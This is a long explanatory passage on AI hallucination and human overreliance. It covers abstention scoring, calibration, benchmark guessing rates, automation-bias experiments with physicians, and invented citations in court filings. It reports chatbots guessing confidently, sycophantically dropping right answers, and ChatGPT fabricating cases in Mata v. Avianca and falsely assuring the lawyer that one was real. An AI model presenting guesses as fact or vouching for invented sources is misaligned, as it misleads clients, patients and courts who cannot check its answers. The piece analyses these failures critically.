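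Scoring models only on correct answers can hide how often they are wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, so o4-mini looks better. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that abstaining earned no points, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question. It got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. The two models could answer about the same share of questions correctly, and differed mainly in how often they guessed when given no instructions about guessing.

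### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy is to charge for wrong answers and say so in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering beats abstaining when the expected score is above zero:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

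Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling the pt terms leaves p > t. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

If the threshold t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain, and at exactly 75% answering and abstaining have the same expected score. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, and the *Nature* version gives 3.) A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. The usual test has a threshold of zero, so a model should guess even if its chance of being right is one in a thousand.

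Stating the rule does not guarantee that a model can follow it. Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they still guessed so often that their scores were negative, worse than if they had never answered.

Small models are worse at using a stated confidence threshold to decide when to abstain. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the words "I abstain" and almost ignored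 the threshold. Even when the prompt gave the probability that a proposed answer was correct, they barely compared it with the threshold.

This penalty, like the one for sycophancy, works only where someone knows which answers are wrong, so it is more useful against invented legal cases than against bad business forecasts.

### Calibration before and after approval training

A model that follows such a rule needs to be well calibrated. When it gives answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them should be correct. Pretrained models are often well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 includes plots, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, that compare the probability the model gave each multiple-choice option with how often that option was right. The two matched closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning.

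Reinforcement learning may have distorted models' probabilities without destroying the information in them. Moon cites work from 2022 in which approval-trained models looked miscalibrated until researchers adjusted temperature, a single setting that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. A developer who has those probabilities and some questions with known answers can make this adjustment, but a lawyer can't make it from the wording of the finished text.

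Approval training also changes how models word their answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared a reward model's scores for plain statements, statements with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", and hedged statements. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters similarly disliked hedging and did not favor emphasis. Training on these preferences would teach a model to drop "I think" from a guess, so the guess reads like a fact. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reported that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, though some did so much more than others.

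These results come from older models, and newer tests partly support them. Moon compared successive training stages of four openly documented models on multiple-choice questions, measuring overconfidence as the average probability a model gave its chosen option minus the share of choices that were right. Overconfidence was 9.3 percentage points higher after training on preferences than after the preceding imitation stage. Moon calls this comparison observational, and two of the four models were trained in nearly the same way, so the number may not hold for other models.

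Training without human approval can also damage calibration. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with automatically checked answers. They tested whether its confidence before reasoning separated the problems it would solve from those it would fail. On a scale where 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation, the original model scored 0.594 and the trained one 0.320, so higher confidence had become a sign of failure. Yet confidence in finished solutions became more useful. Choosing the most common answer among the trained model's solutions gave 57.4% accuracy, and counting only the most confident tenth raised this to 62.8%. Reinforcement learning evidently changes both when a model's confidence is informative and how informative it is.

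### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in six fields. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources (*AA-Omniscience*). The company publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model guessed at, out of those it did not answer correctly. In November 2026, it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In October, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

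The calculation leaves out everything the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. The table converts the October figures to results per 100 questions. The company's overall score is right answers minus wrong ones, so we can infer the split for Claude Opus 5.5. The last column applies the penalty for a threshold of 0.75.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
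|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most answers right, and Carbon has the best score when each error deducts 1 or 3 points. Argon would lead if each error deducted 9. Nobody told the models about these penalties, and doing so might have changed their behaviour, so the table shows only how their default behaviour suits different users. Someone who checks every answer loses little by using the model that guesses more, but someone who can't check should probably prefer Argon, even though it leaves half the questions unanswered.

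A low rate also doesn't prove that a model knows much. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model too small to store many facts. The rate depends on the questions too. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model on the earlier version and 4% on the current one, while GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Because the questions are short and have definite answers, the rate doesn't measure whether a model misreads a contract, leaves out an exception or gives bad advice about a merger.

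Still, the gap between 4% and 59% is far too large to come from the technology alone. Google's models have changed a lot within a year. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first because of its accuracy, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that hallucination rates remained high. Argon, released the following September, scored 5 points lower on accuracy than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but had the lowest guessing rate of any leading model. Carbon then gained 10 points of accuracy and guessed slightly more often. Google seems to have chosen how cautious to make its models, but we can't tell from the scores which part of its training produced that caution, or whether OpenAI and Anthropic chose their higher rates.

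### How much of the problem comes from approval training

Approval training can't be the origin of invented details, because pretrained models produce them before anyone has rated an answer. Kalai and colleagues even cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and InstructGPT's training reduced invented details in tasks such as summarising.

The case against approval training is stronger on how models present guesses. Reward models give hedged answers lower scores, and Moon found more overconfidence after the preference stage. The best controlled evidence is the simulated shop described earlier, where training for customer satisfaction made the same model far more likely to claim that a product had a feature when the model had no information about that feature. The effect may differ in size in commercial models, but the experiment shows that approval training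 can make a model state guesses with confidence.

Replacing human ratings with automatic checks would not fix this by itself, because such checks, like the benchmarks, usually give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute much of the problem to scoring. Their best evidence is an experiment in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four leading models they tested, but it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who adopted it would fall in an accuracy ranking. It is less certain that rankings deter developers. Google released Argon despite its lower accuracy, perhaps because some rankings now penalise errors.

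Many fabricated citations occur because the model answers without retrieval (looking things up in a database or on the web first). A database can supply a page number that the neural network failed to store, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. But search doesn't remove the incentive to guess when it finds nothing, and it doesn't prevent misgrounded answers like the one from Lexis+ AI.

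A short instruction in the user's prompt can greatly change how often a model guesses. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a plain instruction to abstain when evidence was missing eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the models also refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. The wording has to suit the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that an instruction that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, and the researchers had to test 20 paraphrases to find ones that worked. An instruction can also make a model too cautious to be useful. Moon's small models answered between 35% and 61% of questions correctly when forced to respond, so when they abstained on 91%, they withheld many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

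## Why the people using the answers miss the errors

A guess stated as fact does little harm if the reader can tell it is a guess. People who consult a lawyer or a doctor can rarely test the advice directly, so they judge it by signs that usually come with expertise, such as clear writing, detail, cited sources, confidence and internal consistency.

Fluent, detailed writing is evidence that an answer is right only if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose a law partner thinks a junior colleague's memo has a 50% chance of being sound. If 80% of sound memos are fluent and detailed but only 20% of unsound ones are, then seeing that the memo is fluent and detailed should raise the partner's estimate to 80%. Now suppose the memo comes from a chatbot that writes fluent, detailed text in 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones. The partner's estimate should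 then rise from 50% to just over 50%.

Chatbots easily produce all of these signs, whether or not the answer is right. Pretraining teaches them the form of expert writing, and approval training rewards the signs that impress hurried raters. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one such sign was the consistent defence of a wrong answer.

### How well lay readers tell right from wrong

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants had given the right one the higher probability about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained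 information about the answers' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models tested were old, and most participants knew little about the subjects, but a client reading legal advice also knows little about the subject.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied medical advice written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Four physicians rated its answers to 150 patients' questions and classed 44% as low in accuracy. The researchers then showed a selection of answers to 96 lay people without naming the source. Participants called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 81% of doctors' answers and 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as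 the doctors'.

The doctors in this comparison were not at their best, since they were replying to strangers on a website, sometimes with spelling mistakes, and participants found their answers harder to understand. The label "low accuracy" also covered answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate, and these physicians knew they were rating an AI. Six other physicians who rated the answers without knowing the source saw no significant difference in accuracy between the AI and the doctors. The study is therefore better evidence that lay readers can barely tell good AI answers from poor ones than that they prefer bad advice to a doctor's.

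### Trained physicians and planted errors

Even professionals are prone to automation bias, accepting a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from a chatbot's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians took part between June and August 2025, all after a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case along with conventional resources. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors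 into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the answers. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, or 18.3 points when reviewers counted only the physician's top diagnosis.

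The researchers planted the errors, so the trial measures how often physicians miss errors, not how often ChatGPT makes them. The average probably understates the damage in the affected cases. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the other group on the three cases with good advice, the whole loss fell on the other three, where it would be about 28 points. Only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. However, because no group worked without AI, the trial can't separate physicians misled by the errors from any who did worse only because they lacked the help the other group received.

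Planted errors may also differ from a model's own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* examined mistakes the AI had made itself. When physicians saw a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the software hid its wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance. Physicians and models evidently make the same mistakes independently in some cases, so a count of shared errors exaggerates how many the AI caused. Physicians are also a weaker safeguard in those cases, even without automation bias.

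Doctors could in principle notice bad advice by seeing what happens to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as not very sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked no better for one group than the other.

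In one experiment, 70% of treated patients recovered and 20% of untreated ones did, so the correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. In the other experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero. Physicians rated it at 68 for one group and 47 for the other.

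Following the labels limited what the physicians could learn. In the second experiment they treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only six or seven untreated for comparison. But this can't be the full explanation. They left about 19 of the other 30 patients untreated and could see that most of them recovered, yet they still thought the drug worked.

The experiments had no group that received the labels without mention of AI, so they don't show that a label from an AI misleads more than one from a committee. Vinas and colleagues also accept that deferring to a classification system may be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. Still, these physicians learned the result of every decision within seconds, whereas a business strategist may wait years.

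### Explanations help some readers and mislead others

A common proposal is to have the AI explain its answer so that the user can judge the reasoning. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this on 623 lay people, who each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanomas. An image classifier gave a verdict on each photograph, and it was right on ten and wrong on two. Some participants saw only the verdict and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. GPT-4V justified the classifier's verdict whether the verdict was right or wrong.

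| What people saw with the verdict | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Formats that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. This suggests that explanations made people follow the AI more without making them more selective about when to follow it. Written explanations were still the best format overall, because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time, they would do worse with its written explanations than with no AI.

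The misleading explanations applied real criteria to ambiguous features and rarely contained anything invented. One example was the claim that the two halves of a harmless mole didn't match. Lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph, and wrong AI suggestions hardly affected them. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced user may treat the explanation itself as evidence. This is plausible, and medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time,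 so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much.

An experiment with specialists gives firmer evidence that explanations can help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. When GPT-4 was wrong, they followed it about 30% of the time. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong top choice 63–80% of the time, perhaps because a list of five looks complete.

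It is less clear that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong ones about as rarely, between 25% and 31% of the time. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it used it, with 80% of cases right compared with 75% otherwise. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. The safest conclusion is that specialists can read a detailed explanation without becoming as deferential as lay people, and that the format matters.

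### Warnings and stated uncertainty

Most chatbots carry a short notice that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 people that compared such a notice with more detailed information about the risks. The detailed version lowered trust in chatbots for health information. It didn't make people more confident overall about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, though it did for those who already understood AI fairly well. The experiment measured only attitudes, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have caught more errors.

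A general warning applies equally to every answer, so people who heed it still can't tell which answers to check. Wording that varies with the model's confidence is more promising. Steyvers and colleagues found that people believed an answer least when it began with "I am not sure", more when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and most when it began with "I am sure". They then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. In those ratings, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

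However, their own answers didn't improve. A person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one, although the doubt may be enough for a lawyer with a database to look it up.

Giving people more detail about an AI's uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Shading the words the model was least sure of made people agree with the AI more. Showing a confidence score for each step of the argument made them consult outside sources less, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. Neither reliably improved accuracy. The model produced the scores itself and they were often too high, so people who trusted them were still relying on the AI to assess its own answers.

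In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had better results with scores from other models. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged over three models from different families. Qazi and colleagues report that this group scored 7.6 points higher, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9. The other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they might have made themselves.

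### Asking the chatbot to check itself

A cheaper check is to ask the same chatbot whether its answer is right. How much this helps depends on how often the chatbot approves an answer that is in fact wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong and approved}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{approved} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. An outside reviewer who approves one wrong answer in ten, for reasons unrelated to why the chatbot got it wrong, lets one error through. Now suppose the chatbot reviews its own work, and seven of the ten errors come from something it learned wrongly, such as a rule that a court has since overturned. It approves those seven for the same reason that it wrote them. If it also approves one in ten of the other three, about 7.3 errors get through. Both reviewers may look equally careful on other material, but the chatbot's errors in reviewing are not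 independent of its errors in writing.

Asking again is better at catching random guesses, which tend to change from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's birthdays did. A lawyer who repeats a question in a new conversation may expose an invented case but won't expose the overturned rule. Repeating the question in the same conversation is less informative, because the model is continuing text that includes its first answer.

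Users can't reliably catch errors by asking a model "are you sure?", because it may confirm a wrong answer or apologize for a right one. Sycophancy can lead a model to abandon a right answer when the user sounds doubtful, as GPT-5.4-mini often did under repeated pressure in Naveed and Fain's tests.

Self-checks still carry some information. When Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether its own answers to trivia questions were true, it rated a right answer as more likely to be true than a wrong one 78% of the time. People who read its explanations did much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but a user who sees only "yes" or "no" loses most of the detail in the model's probabilities. A different company's model should share fewer of the original's errors, though it was probably trained on much of the same text. Looking up the court's decision is a more independent check,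 because its text doesn't depend on what any model has learned.

### Fewer errors, less vigilance

Better models make fewer errors, but people who rarely find errors may stop looking. Suppose a model makes errors in 10 of 100 answers and a wary lawyer catches 90% of them, so one reaches the client. Its successor makes errors in only 2 of 100, but the lawyer has relaxed and catches 40%, so 1.2 reach the client. The new model seems much safer to the lawyer, who now corrects fewer than one answer in a hundred instead of nine, even though slightly more errors get through.

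These catch rates are hypothetical, and a better model doesn't have to lead to this result. The lawyer in the example would do at least as well as before by catching half of the new model's errors. But this may be hard if developers have removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the good start, and its error rate was much higher than that of the improved model in the example.

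People are probably most tempted to stop checking AI answers in fields that rely on judgment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. Checking whether a legal strategy is sound, for example, may take longer than writing the memo that proposes it.

### When people catch errors, and when they reject good advice

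Checking can still catch errors. When given wrong suggestions, the very experienced mammogram readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. In a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced trainees had much lower odds of automation bias, though the sample was too small for a precise estimate. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses.

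Experts also seem to do better when they form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues measured the share of participants who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who received written explanations, this share was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's answer first. Accuracy after a second look was about the same in either order, so forming an opinion first may help keep doctors' judgment independent without making their diagnoses more accurate overall. The lay people and physicians who deferred most were also the least accurate without AI, so the people with the most to gain from the advice were the least able to spot its errors.

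In other experiments, clinicians made the opposite mistake and rejected correct answers from an AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with an image-reading AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. Their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time when they deferred to the AI and 31.7% of the time when they overruled it. Professors overruled it more often than residents did, and most of their rejections were mistakes too. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the esophagus, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

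Those systems read images, but doctors may also make too little use of language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to a chatbot, while the others used only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, and that the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Those with access may have rejected good answers, asked poor questions or not asked at all. If they rejected good answers, a general warning to trust AI less would have made them reject more.

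## Invented cases and false quotations in court filings

In most professional work, nobody goes back to check the AI's answer, so the errors that readers miss stay hidden. Court filings are a partial exception, because the other side has a reason to look up the cases a lawyer cites, and judges often publish what they find. Courts have therefore built up a long, though far from complete, public record of AI errors in professional work.

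### From prompt to sanction in Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because it was filed after the two-year limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Judge Castel (2023) reconstructed what happened next in *Mata v. Avianca*.

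Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm had limited access to federal cases and no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was a kind of super search engine. His first prompt told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and its answer supported that argument without citing any cases. ChatGPT invented cases when he then told it to provide supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases.

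In these prompts, the users all told the chatbot which answer would help, and none asked whether the argument was right. Sycophancy may have contributed, but a model without a legal database may invent citations even when nobody has signalled a preference. The court record isn't enough to separate the two causes.

Another lawyer at the firm, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief because Schwartz wasn't admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find seven of the decisions. The court couldn't find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and he submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

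One of the supposed decisions was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, who missed a flight because of overbooking. Its docket number and page in the law reports belong to other cases. Another invented decision cites itself as precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* gibberish and said that reading just the opening passages would have shown that it was fake. Schwartz had searched for the case and failed to find it, but he kept relying on it.

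Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT replied that the case was real and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May 2023 he implied that this assurance had misled him. In June he said he had asked only after the court raised the possibility of sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. If the later account is true, the chatbot's assurance came too late to explain how the invented cases reached the court.

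On 22 June 2023, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He found bad faith largely because the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had owned up in March or April.

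### What the count of cases can show

*Mata* was the first incident of its kind to become widely known, but there were others earlier in 2023 in Brazil, Western Australia and Maine. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists them. The database had 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, an increase of about five a day. The October total, which includes 1,492 cases from the United States, comes from Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data and analysed a copy of the database.

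A case normally enters the database when a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing, and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which the use of AI was not confirmed. Some entries record only a warning, so 2,184 is not the number of people courts have punished.

Most of the American entries involve people who represented themselves, so the total isn't a count of lawyers. Vaquill AI counted 885 entries involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn had found 160 and 114 in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, so the self-represented share was about 60% both times. Many of these people can't afford a lawyer, and they are poorly placed to judge a chatbot's legal argument.

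Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, also found that 90% of the 129 firms and public offices behind these filings were solo practices or firms with no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms make up much of the American profession, and some, like Schwartz's, have limited access to databases, so this doesn't prove that they are more careless. The 129 included two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan.

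The database can't tell us how often AI-assisted filings contain errors. The number of decisions in it depends on three quantities that nobody knows:

$$\text{decisions listed} = \text{filings written with AI} \times \text{share with a serious error} \times \text{share of those that lead to a listed decision}$$

Suppose people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 1% of them contain a serious error, and one in ten of those errors leads to a listed decision. The database gains 100 entries. If the number of documents later rises to a million a year and the error rate falls to 0.4%, the database gains 400 entries a year, even though each document is less than half as likely to contain a serious error. The count could also stay flat while the error rate rose, if opponents checked filings less carefully.

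Charlotin's database omits errors that nobody notices and those that a court handles without a published decision. In England and Wales, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker with 101 entries. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), Lee told the *Guardian* that this may be the "tip of the iceberg" because many lower courts never publish their decisions. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases then in Charlotin's database were a tiny share of American litigation. Incidents may be both undercounted and rare, but the database gives a minimum number and many examples of what goes wrong, which is more than most professions have.

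### Nonexistent cases, false quotations and misstated holdings

A nonexistent case is the easiest error to prove. In a recent English dispute over about £16 million, a barrister for one of two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The dispute was one of at least 25 cases from 2026 that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found in published judgments from England and Wales, all involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026).

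False quotations from real cases take longer to find than invented cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. All but a few of the cited cases existed, so someone checking only for existence would have passed most of the citations. The lawyer said he had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and filed the results without rereading them. Someone who asks only for better prose may not expect new quotations or look for them.

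A misstated holding is even harder to spot. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, examined briefs by Steven Howe, who was representing a man convicted of drug offences. The trial judge had increased the man's recommended sentence range because of his leading role in the crime. Howe told the appeals court that it had reversed such an increase on similar facts in *United States v. Washington*, when it had actually upheld the increase. He also cited *United States v. Anthony*, in which the court did overturn an increase, but because of a counting method that had no bearing on his client's appeal.

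These briefs also contained invented quotations, which a text search would have exposed. If Howe had paraphrased *Washington* instead, a search would have turned up nothing suspicious, and only someone who read the decision would have discovered that the court had ruled the opposite way.

Howe had practised for 40 years with no disciplinary record. He said that a member of staff had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool, to create a first draft, and that he had then worked on it for six hours. His work didn't remove the errors, which is consistent with the automation bias that researchers have found in doctors. But he may have spent most of that time adding to the draft, and he admitted that he hadn't adequately checked it.

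The three kinds of error often occur in the same filing. Charlotin's entry on *Mata* lists ten fabrications of case law, seven misrepresentations and one false quotation. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, two Tennessee lawyers made all three kinds of error before the Sixth Circuit, including more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*.

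### Legal research tools that search a database

Schwartz's chatbot had no database of cases, but Howe's tool came from the company that owns Westlaw. Such products use retrieval, which should make invented cases rarer. They can still misstate a holding if the search returns the wrong case or the model misreads the right one.

Magesh and colleagues wrote just over 200 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?*, the evaluation that exposed Lexis+ AI's answer about a fictitious judge. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4, which had no legal database. They marked each answer by hand, counting it as a hallucination if it stated the law incorrectly or cited a source that didn't support it.

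By this measure, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, Westlaw's tool on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI often gave an incomplete answer or none, a difference that a lawyer comparing only hallucination rates would have missed.

Retrieval therefore helped but didn't solve the problem. The researchers included difficult questions and some with false premises, such as the one about the judge, so the percentages don't measure how often an ordinary search will go wrong. Although the journal published the figures in 2025, they describe products from 2024, and the companies have changed their tools and models since then.

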